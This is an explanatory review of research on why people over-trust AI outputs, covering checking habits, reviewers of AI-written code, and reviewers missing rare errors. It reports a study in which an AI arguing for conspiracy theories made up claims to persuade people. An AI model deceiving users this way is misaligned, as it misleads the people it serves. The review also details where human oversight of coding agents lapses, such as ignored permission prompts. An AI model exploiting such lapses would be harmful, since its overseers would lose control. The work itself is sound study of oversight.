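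Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found that the truth was not consistently more persuasive than falsehood among people who were unsure. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference between the two changes could be due to chance, and standard GPT-4o produced similar results. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

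Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among people whom the AI had encouraged to believe the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group). Costello and colleagues point out that this AI seemed more collaborative because it was supporting an idea that people already found partly credible. People also said that it gave them more new information, some of which it had made up. After participants learned that the AI had misled them and discussed its false claims with another AI, their belief in the theory fell below its starting level.

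### Why people in some studies learned without feedback

In earlier studies, people without feedback could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones, probably because they had more information to judge by. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, gave people time to get to know two advisers and then let them choose which to hear from. In one experiment, 50 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. One adviser was right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Without feedback, people chose the more accurate adviser 57% of the time, a small but reliable preference. In another experiment, people judged whether historical events had happened before or after a given date. The 28 people without feedback chose the better adviser 45% of the time, which is no clear preference, while the 34 who received feedback chose it 67% of the time.

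The table compares the evidence provided by agreement in these experiments, Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The agreement columns show how many times each adviser would agree with a typical participant during the learning period.

| Experiment | How often people were right alone | Questions with each adviser | Agreements with better adviser | Agreements with worse adviser | Told advisers apart without feedback? |
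|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pescetelli and Yeung | 71% | 100 | 63 | 54 | yes, in their use of advice |
| Jaquiery and Yeung, dots | 71% | 60 | 38 | 33 | slightly |
| Jaquiery and Yeung, dates | 59% | 15 | 8.3 | 7.7 | no |
| Jones and colleagues | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 | no |

People told the advisers apart when the better one agreed with them at least five more times than the worse one. The difference was about half an agreement in the dates task and zero in Jones and colleagues' design. Numerical advice can offer further clues. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's study, advisers gave a year and a range around it, so an absurd year or a very wide range could reveal that an adviser knew little.

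Someone who asks an AI about things they don't know is more like Jones and colleagues' participants than like the people in the dots tasks.

Errors that people recognise can also reduce reliance. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for right answers in a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to persuade them. In one group the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Accuracy was 55.1% when it argued for the wrong answer, against 70.2% for people who worked alone. But people followed it less as the quiz went on, by about one percentage point per question, and the decline was clear only when it argued for the wrong answer.

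In the same study, some people stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They may have known more than other participants, which could explain part of the difference, but Liu and colleagues found no comparable drop when the persuader was human. People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right, so these quiz-takers could also recognise more false claims than Jones and colleagues' participants.

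### How far the results extend

An ordinary chatbot does not usually defend an assigned answer against all objections, and most of its errors are unintended. The adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments was instructed to persuade, which probably helps explain why it was so successful. The instruction doesn't explain why the adviser's record made no difference without feedback, because the record also made no difference when the advice was a one-line hint with no argument.

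Participants earned no bonus for correct answers. A bonus might have led them to examine the arguments more carefully and reject more false claims, but it could not have shown them which of their confident answers were wrong.

Everyone in the no-feedback groups was an undergraduate at the same US university, and their average age was about 21. The older online participants in Experiment 4 also learned from feedback, but the researchers did not test them without it.

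The sessions were also very short. Conversations in Experiment 1 averaged 1.2 minutes, so people had used the adviser for about five minutes before the last question. Over months of use, they would have more chances to notice it contradicting itself or to learn the right answer from someone else. Jones and colleagues tested only immediate, authoritative feedback or none, whereas much of the feedback in ordinary life is late and ambiguous. Someone who follows an AI's calorie figures and gains weight may realise that something was wrong but not know whether it was the figures, the portions or the snacks they forgot to count.

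## Why people check less the longer they use an AI

People can often find out whether an AI's answer was right by checking it. They can weigh the ingredients of a lunch, look up a source or read the AI's code. But each check takes time, so people choose how many answers to check, and they tend to check fewer when they trust the AI more. Their trust therefore affects how much evidence they collect about whether that trust is justified.

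### The checking loop

A person who trusts an AI checks fewer of its answers, so they see fewer of its errors and trust it even more.

Suppose that the calorie AI is wrong 30% of the time. A person checks 20% of its answers by weighing the food, and recognises half of the errors among the answers they check, perhaps because they forget to count the cooking oil. The share of all answers that they see to be wrong is

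0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 3%

If an AI is right 70% of the time, a user who checks one in five answers and catches half of the errors in them will find errors in 3 of every 20 answers checked. If they count only the checked answers, they will conclude that the AI is right 85% of the time, which is too high because their checks miss half of the errors. If they also count every unchecked answer as correct, they will conclude that it is right 97% of the time.

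People's beliefs about how often the AI is wrong affect how much checking seems worthwhile. Someone who thinks the AI is wrong 3% of the time needs stakes ten times as high to justify a check as someone who knows it is wrong 30% of the time.

The table shows a person who checks every answer in the first month. After that, the share of answers they check each month is four times the error rate they noticed the month before, counting unchecked answers as correct.

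| Month | Answers checked | Answers seen to be wrong | Accuracy the person infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 9% | 91% |
| 3 | 36% | 5.4% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 22% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| 6 | 8% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The AI's error rate is the same in month 6 as in month 1, but checking falls by 40% every month because the person takes the lack of visible errors as success. If they counted only the answers they checked, they would find errors in 15% of them every month and keep checking 60% of answers. The decline also depends on the person missing some errors in the answers they check. If they recognised every one, they would see a 30% error rate in the first month and keep checking everything.

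The multiple of four is arbitrary, and a more cautious person might escape the loop. Someone who checked a share of answers equal to seven times the error rate they had noticed would also keep checking everything.

People may also take other people's lack of complaints as evidence that an AI is reliable. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates users who are influenced by how much others rely on an AI. As this influence grew, the rate of checking fell from 0.292 to 0.004, and over-reliance rose from 0.303 to 0.513. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from real users, but the mechanism is plausible because colleagues who have stopped checking find few errors to report.

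### What people assume about unchecked answers

People get what psychologists call selective feedback when they learn the outcomes of only some of their decisions. For example, an employer sees how well the people they hired perform, but not how well rejected applicants would have done.

Selective feedback does not always mislead people. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse as a result. They remembered the outcomes they had seen, but they also used general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience.

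This could help or harm AI users, depending on what they believe about the AI. The optimist from the earlier examples expects 90% accuracy and gives that belief the weight of ten checked answers. They then check 20 of 100 new answers and find three errors. If they ignore the 80 unchecked answers, their estimate falls to 26/30, or 87%. If they assume that 90% of the unchecked answers were right, it falls only to 98/110, or 89%. If they assume that all of them were right, it rises to 106/110, or 96%.

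If people assume that the answers they didn't check were as accurate as they expected, their expectation therefore becomes harder to change, even if they don't assume that every unchecked answer was right. *Constructivist Coding* did not test which assumption people make about AI advice. The loop between growing trust and less checking is much weaker if they do not count unchecked answers as successes.

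Even people who reason well from what they see can fail to learn how good an AI is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a decision-maker who learns whether a machine was right only if they act. For example, a doctor might find out whether a suspected tumour was real by operating, but not by sending the patient home. In the model, the decision-maker may never settle whether the machine is better than they are, and may keep overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. They may also wrongly conclude that the machine is better.

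Luck can also lead people to check less. In the calorie example, a check finds no error 85% of the time, so there is about a 20% chance that the first ten checks all find no error (0.85¹⁰). Someone who then stops checking won't see the later errors that could change their mind.

Mistaken trust in an AI can last when people have to check its answers to learn how good they are, because people who trust the answers have less reason to check. Someone who doubts the answers but still uses the AI has a reason to check them, and may find that they are better than expected. *The road not taken* (2026) discusses a similar problem with mistaken distrust in social impressions, where people talk to those who seem approachable and avoid others, so they never discover that a bad impression was wrong.

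### Complacency and competing tasks

Researchers studied the decline of checking long before people took advice from chatbots. In experiments by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand in a flight simulator while an automated system monitored the engines. The system missed some malfunctions, which people were supposed to notice. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

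After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people noticed failures well with either kind. They could therefore recognise the failures when they looked, but they looked less often when they had other things to do.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. People can also stop checking without deciding to, whereas the checking loop so far has treated checking as a deliberate choice based on an estimate of accuracy.

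Both kinds of decline appear in interviews about everyday AI use. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users about times they had accepted an AI's output without evaluating it carefully. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some chose to skip checks when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry. One called this a problem of discipline, not of awareness. Others realised only afterwards that they had not been paying attention. One began checking again after an AI cited a nonexistent article.

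#### How long a visible error keeps people alert

The same researchers then tested whether a visible failure makes people check more carefully. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. Each person received two correct programs, two with a defect that caused an automatic test to fail, and two with a silent defect that the test did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee a correct program.

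Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure in the same round. They fixed 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came immediately after the failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when one correct program came in between. If that correct program had simply undone the vigilance caused by the failure, the rate should have returned to about 39%.

The 9% figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but a sample this small cannot show how quickly people relax after an error. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

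### Reviewers of AI-written code

When an AI agent proposes a change to a software project, a human reviewer usually decides whether to accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 such reviews from public projects over about seven months in 2025. The 400 reviewers had each reviewed at least ten changes by agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They could approve a change, request corrections or just comment.

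The table compares the reviews that people wrote when they were newest to AI-written code with those they wrote when they were most experienced.

| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

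Approvals rose by half, and comments fell by 22%. But only 52% of reviewers became more likely to approve between the first and second halves of their own reviews, while 28% became less likely and 20% did not change. Even in the last tenth, more than half of the reviews did not approve the change, so reviewers were not approving everything automatically.

Approvals of AI-written changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This suggests that reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The AI agents' code had changed, or reviewers had started treating it differently.

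#### Whether the code improved

Yu and colleagues did not directly measure how the code's quality changed over time. The companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, and reviewers should approve more changes if the changes are better.

Some of the evidence suggests that the reviewers changed. Each reviewer's experience predicted approvals better than the date did, whereas an improvement in the agents would have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. Among reviewers who dealt with more than one agent, approval rates for Copilot, Devin and Codex each rose by about nine or ten percentage points. Three companies' products are unlikely to have improved equally, although few reviewers provided enough data for this comparison.

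But experience with an agent can also improve the code it writes. A team that has used one for months may have learned which jobs suit it and how to describe them, so its experienced reviewers may see better code than newcomers on other teams do. The code changes did not get smaller over the period, but they could still have contained fewer mistakes.

Yu and colleagues think habituation, a reflexive decline in scrutiny after repeated good experiences, fits the data best. Their main reason is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect the code just as closely.

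This argument is weak because comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. Reviewers comment mostly when they find something to change, so if the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would approve more and comment less. The typical delay between a proposed change and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that doesn't show how long reviewers spent inspecting the code, because most of the delay could have been time in a queue.

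*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later study of the same reviews, examined the wording of 10,104 comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the average length was about 17.5 words in both the first and last tenths. The comments also became no less varied or technically specific, and no less likely to ask a question or propose an action.

This is slight evidence that reviewers aren't merely going through the motions, since people who do that might write vaguer comments. But a reviewer who skims most changes and reads a few carefully would leave the same record. Both studies use the same data and have the same lead author, so the later one does not independently confirm the rise in approvals.

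### When checking less makes sense

Checking an AI's work less closely can be reasonable even if it means missing some errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how long a worker should spend checking an AI's output. A simplified version of the model shows why we can't tell from checking time alone whether the worker trusts the AI too much.

Suppose that each minute of checking removes half of the remaining errors. Another minute is worth its cost only while enough errors remain, so there is a point at which a sensible worker stops. This point depends on how much a minute of work and a mistake each cost, not on how many errors there were to begin with. If it is reached when 5% of answers are still wrong, then

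minutes of checking per answer = log₂(believed error rate / 5%)

| AI's actual error rate | Error rate the worker believes | Minutes of checking | Answers still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3 | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 5% |
| 40% | 10% | 1 | 20% |

A worker who cuts checking from three minutes to one may be responding correctly to a better AI, or may have come to trust a bad one. The two cases save the same amount of time and differ only in the rate of errors that get through, which is 5% with the better AI and 20% with the bad one.

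*Counting the Bandages* makes the same predictions. If workers know the AI's error rate, a better AI mainly reduces the time they spend checking and doesn't necessarily reduce the number of errors they miss, unless it becomes so good that checking isn't worthwhile. Workers who trust the AI too much work faster and make more mistakes. The paper cites a study that fits this prediction. Consultants were given a task chosen because the AI handled it badly, and those who had the AI worked faster and were wrong more often than those without it.

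Workers need to know the error rate to decide how much to check, but they can estimate it only by checking. The worker in the last row doesn't know that 20% of what they pass on is wrong, so they see no reason to spend more than a minute on each answer.

The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found could reflect habituation, justified trust, or both. A reviewer can rightly check less as the code improves, then keep relaxing after it stops improving. To tell the two apart, Yu and colleagues would have needed to know how many defects reviewers missed, for example from bugs found later or from errors planted in the code.

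### How experienced users supervise coding agents

More experienced users of coding agents also let them act without approval more often. Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's computer, originally asked users to approve each action by default, though they could choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

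Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

This interpretation is reasonable, but a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are supervising just as carefully. People who approve each action can refuse one when the agent asks, so they have less need to interrupt. People who approve everything automatically can only stop an action by interrupting. The rate could therefore rise even if people objected to fewer actions overall.

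Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions provided missing context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these proportions are the same for experienced users, those users interrupt to provide context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

The comparison is also partly between different people, because those who were unhappy with the agent's work probably gave up long before their 750th session. The people who remained may have had good reason to supervise less. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

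Counts of approvals and interruptions also don't include what people do after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5–5.2% of turns, but more often let it finish and then asked for corrections. They did this even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code.

Experienced users seem to check individual actions less and rely more on watching the work and judging the result. This can work well when a web page looks wrong, because the user can see the problem and ask the agent to fix it. It works badly for actions that cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, and for defects that do not show in the result.

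#### Clicking through permission prompts

People who still approve each action may not examine it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they were willing to object when a decision seemed to deserve attention.

A 97% approval rate could be appropriate, because most commands are safe. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

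This experiment measured how often people caught a known error, which could not be measured from the code-review records. The commands were clearly dangerous, so people who missed them had probably stopped reading the requests closely. Habituation would produce the decline from 17% to 5%, and a better agent can't explain it because Anthropic had planted the errors.

The size of the decline is less certain. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been those who worked fastest and read least. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at risk. Each saw only one dangerous command, which may have made it easier to miss. Anthropic also used the results to argue for its own product, an automated check that replaces most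 permission requests and blocked 89% of the same commands.

By June 2026, 62% of users had avoided requests by either using a mode that skips them or clicking "don't ask again" for commands run on their computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. A person whose attention has drifted may look more closely the next time something seems odd, but a setting stays in place until somebody changes it, so it can keep checking near zero even after the person begins to have doubts.

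### When people check but still miss the error

We can't tell how many errors people will find from how much they check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants did more than run the required test in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a known outcome, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of those 65 (43%). This is close to the half assumed in the calorie example.

Many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the total should have been zero, but running the example provided or asking the agent to check its own work probably would not have. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only checks that were not aimed at any particular requirement. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect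 but did not recognise it.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. People who often used AI agents, however, were no more thorough or successful than those who seldom did, so regular use had apparently not taught them how to find an agent's mistakes.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had performed. In the next three, participants were no more likely to make extra checks (91%, versus 92% before), but they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Practice with the tasks may explain part of this improvement, but the result still suggests that people can learn to check better during repeated use, at least when they find out they have missed something.

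Without that information, participants had little reason to change. When they failed to fix the problem in a silent-defect task and rated their confidence, 79% of their ratings were four or five out of five.

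## How the error rate affects whether reviewers notice errors

Even reviewers who look at every output can miss errors because errors are rare. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, where people look through images for a target such as a weapon or a tumour. People miss a larger share of the targets when a smaller share of the images contain one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

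If reviewing AI output works the same way, frequent errors should keep reviewers alert, but that depends on whether they know how often the AI errs.

### Searching for rare targets

In one experiment, volunteers searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed about 20% of the weapons when 20 of 40 bags contained one, and about 40% when 20 of 1,000 did. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes this result and a similar one from a Boston hospital, where researchers slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 healthy ones into a breast-screening service's normal work over several months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Radiologists who read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases were cancers, missed 12%. The rarity of cancer in normal screening may not explain the whole difference, because reading a special set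 of cases differs from normal work in other ways.

Some targets appear much less than 2% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014) found in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that players of a mobile game about airport screening were especially likely to miss items that almost never appeared. Researchers have seldom tested such low rates in the laboratory, because a person would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of targets.

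### Why people miss them

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets (1–30% of images) and searches with common ones (40–60%). Sensitivity, or how well people could tell whether a target was present, was about the same in both. But the criterion, or how much evidence people needed before they reported a target, was about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat exaggerated.

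People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), Kunar, Watson and colleagues review eye-tracking evidence showing that most misses of rare targets happened because searchers stopped before looking at the target. Telling people to slow down did not remove the effect.

A higher criterion can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and that accepting a wrong output is as bad as rejecting a right one. The reviewer should then reject an output when it is more likely to be wrong than right. In the bell-curve model from the first section, a suspicion level of x is e^(d′x) times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the odds that an output with suspicion x is wrong are

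p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

These odds are even when x equals

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

This is the best criterion. The table shows what it implies for a reviewer with a sensitivity of d′ = 1.5.

| Error rate the reviewer expects | Best criterion | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| 30% | 0.56 | 57% | 9% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 24% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 2.59 | 3% | 0.04% |

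If the error rate really is 2%, this reviewer does best with a criterion that catches only 3% of errors. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 are wrong, and the reviewer catches about one of them. With the criterion suited to a 30% error rate, the reviewer would catch about 11 but also reject about 92 correct outputs.

The best criterion is lower if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, the best criterion is ln((1 − p)/(kp))/d′, where p is the error rate and d′ measures how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct outputs. At a 2% error rate and k = 49, the criterion falls back to zero, and a reviewer with a d′ of about 1.5 catches 77% of errors and rejects 23% of correct outputs.

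Real searchers shift their criterion less than implied by the formula, which treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The volunteers in the baggage experiment caught 80% of weapons when half the bags held one, which implies a d′ of about 1.7 if their criterion was zero. With that sensitivity, someone following the formula would catch about 7% of weapons when 2% of bags held one, but the volunteers caught about 60%. They may have considered a missed weapon worse than a false alarm, or adjusted too little. The fall from 57% to 3% in the table is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

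### The error rate the reviewer believes in

The p in the formula is the error rate the reviewer expects. The true rate affects the criterion only if the reviewer can learn it.

Suppose the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but the reviewer believes it is wrong 2% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 30 are wrong, and the reviewer catches about one. A reviewer who was equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but knew the true error rate, would catch about 17 and wrongly reject about seven. The first reviewer rejects only about one answer in 100, which seems to confirm that errors are rare.

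Even a reviewer who starts with the right expectation could come to expect too few errors. Suppose the reviewer expects 30% of answers to be wrong at first, then uses the share rejected in each batch as the expected error rate for the next. The best criterion rejects fewer answers than are wrong, so the expected rate falls from 30% to 24%, 19%, 16%, 13% and then 10%. By the sixth batch, the reviewer catches about a quarter of the errors. Unlike the decline of checking with experience, this can happen even to someone who examines every answer.

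Cox, Kravitz and Mitroff (2021, *Great expectations*) directly tested how expectations affect search. Two groups did the same search task without feedback, after opening instructions that differed slightly in what they implied about the number of targets. The difference had a major effect on how people searched. Cox and colleagues warn that without feedback, expectations can become self-fulfilling, because searchers who assume that hard-to-spot targets are rare stop looking before they find any and conclude that they were right.

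#### What feedback does when errors are rare

Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion rose by about one standard deviation more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect no target. People without feedback may not realise how rare the targets are.

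In some tasks, people without feedback shift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time into two categories. As one category became rarer, people who received no feedback began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Likewise, if an AI starts making fewer errors and its reviewer isn't told, the reviewer might begin objecting to answers that once seemed fine. However, when researchers withheld feedback in searches for road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the usual shift disappeared but did not reverse.

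These results count against the drift in the example above, since they suggest that people do not always conclude from a lack of detected targets that targets are rare. But they fit the idea that people respond to the rate they believe is true, which they can learn from feedback or by being told. In the first mammogram experiment below, participants knew how common the cancers were and received no feedback, and they still missed a larger share of the cancers when cancers were rare.

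### When a computer marks suspicious areas

Hospitals have used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to examine. Kunar and colleagues tested how such marks affect the search for rare cancers in experiments with 24 volunteers each. The researchers pasted images of tumours onto normal mammograms and trained the volunteers to recognise the tumours.

In the first experiment, volunteers looked for one particular tumour without any aid. They missed 0.7% of the tumours when half the images contained one and 10.2% when 2% did. The researchers let people correct answers they immediately recognised as slips, and without those corrections the second figure would have been 18.5%. Responding "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row had apparently made it easy to press the wrong key.

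In the second experiment, a red box marked a suspicious area on some images. Of the images with a tumour, 60% had a box around the tumour, 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the healthy images also had a box. Participants knew that the boxes could be wrong. Two more experiments repeated the comparison with several kinds of tumour and benign lump, so that participants no longer knew exactly what to look for. The table shows the share of cancers they missed when 2% of images contained a cancer.

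| What people searched for | No aid in the experiment | Box around the cancer | Box in the wrong place | Aid in use, but no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known tumour | 10.2% | 5.6% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Several kinds of lump | 20.0% | 3.0% | 24.4% | 16.3% |

With one known tumour, correct boxes helped, but people with the aid missed far more of the unmarked tumours than people without it. Averaged over all the tumours, people missed about 11.5% with the aid and 10.2% without it. These figures come from different groups, and the group with the aid searched five times as many images, so the aid was not necessarily harmful overall, but it did not clearly help either.

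Kunar and colleagues attribute the extra misses to over-reliance on the aid, but the prevalence effect could produce the same result. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box contained a tumour (0.5%), compared with 80 of the 1,250 images with one (6.4%), so people had good reason to be less suspicious of images without a box. Targets are rarer in the places a fairly accurate aid leaves unmarked, which makes its misses hard for people to catch.

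With several kinds of lump, by contrast, people using the aid missed about 10% of cancers, half as many as people without it, and did no worse when cancers were rare. But they also reported a lump in about 36% of healthy images, compared with 13% for people without the aid. Much of the improvement may have come from people being more willing to report lumps.

#### Messages in place of boxes

A bright box draws the eye, which might explain why people neglect the rest of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with text beside the mammogram. Across four experiments, 152 volunteers each searched 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of those 30 and 90 of the 270 healthy images. The volunteers received no feedback during the main task.

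On average, people still missed more cancers when the aid hadn't flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a healthy image. They needed stronger evidence to report a cancer (a higher criterion) on unflagged images, as expected from the prevalence effect, because 5% of those images contained cancers, compared with 18% of the flagged ones.

The gap in misses between unflagged and flagged images was larger when unflagged images were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" than when they had no label. These labels seem to have discouraged searching more than the absence of a label did. People missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others. But when it displayed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, people missed more cancers on flagged images than on unflagged ones, which Patterson and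 Kunar could not explain.

### Changing how often people see a target

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied people who label images to train AI systems. The labellers decided whether white blood cells were blasts, which the researchers describe as cancerous. In earlier laboratory data, students missed 51.1% of blasts when only 10% of the cells were blasts.

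Taking a majority vote made misses more common. If each of three people is independently right with probability q, the majority is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is less than q whenever q is below one half. When most people miss a target for the same reason, adding more people makes the majority more likely to miss it.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Everyone labelled a stream of cells and received feedback on a third of them, which were mixed in with the rest. Among the cells without feedback, 20% were blasts for all users. Among the cells with feedback, 20% were blasts for some users and 50% for others.

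When 20% of the feedback images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the main stream and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, although the main stream was the same. This response was partly reasonable, because they could not tell feedback images from main-stream images before answering, and blasts made up 30% of all the images they saw instead of 20%. Proposals to plant errors among an AI's real outputs rely on the same principle.

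Some users gave a probability that each cell was a blast instead of a yes or no. This allowed Epping and colleagues to correct the labels afterwards with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. A positive β raises every probability. The researchers estimated α and β from the cells whose true type they knew.

Among users with 20% feedback, correcting each person's answers separately and then averaging nine of the corrected answers still missed about 55% of the blasts. Applying the correction again to the averages reduced the misses to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of only about 3%. The averages had already separated blasts from other cells quite well, but many blasts fell just below the 50% cut-off. People's judgments contained more information than their final labels suggested, but finding the right correction required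 known answers, which reviewers don't have when errors are hidden.

### An AI label on a visible mistake

Reviewers' expectations may also depend on whose judgment they are reviewing. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student exercise that had received 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given this score and others that an AI had.

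The score was always wrong. Teachers could work out the fair score from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The score was too harsh for a student with four correct answers, who deserved 8, and too lenient for a student with one, who deserved 2. Each teacher then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Original score | Average distance from fair score, "colleague" | Average distance from fair score, "AI" |
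|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

After a harsh score, teachers left a larger error when they thought an AI had given the score. The difference was 0.20 points in the raw averages and 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers. After a lenient score, thinking an AI had given it made no reliable difference.

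If teachers had simply expected an AI to err less often than a colleague, they should have been slower to correct it whether its score was too harsh or too lenient. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh score made the AI seem competent, but their evidence is inconsistent. Their analysis of causes implies that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability after a harsh score, but they write in their summary of the ratings that teachers considered human graders more able after both harsh and lenient scores. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own score, so the ratings may partly have been a way to justify that choice.

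The label mattered less than the original score. The original was three points off, and teachers' scores were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score on average, even though they could see the marked answers. Some teachers may have disagreed that the list determined the grade, since several commented that grading should consider a student's circumstances. Each teacher reviewed only one score, so the experiment cannot show how the error rate affects what reviewers notice.

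### From images to arguments, code and reports

People who review an AI's code or arguments also have to decide how long to look and how much evidence they need before they object. The rarity of errors could plausibly affect both decisions, and it may have done so for Anthropic's testers, who each saw only one dangerous command.

But judging a single AI answer may be more like sorting items one at a time than searching an image, and in sorting tasks the prevalence effect depends heavily on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite a study in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and showed the effect only when they learned whether they had been right. A low error rate may therefore affect reviewers who never learn the correct answers less than it affects airport screeners who get feedback in a laboratory.

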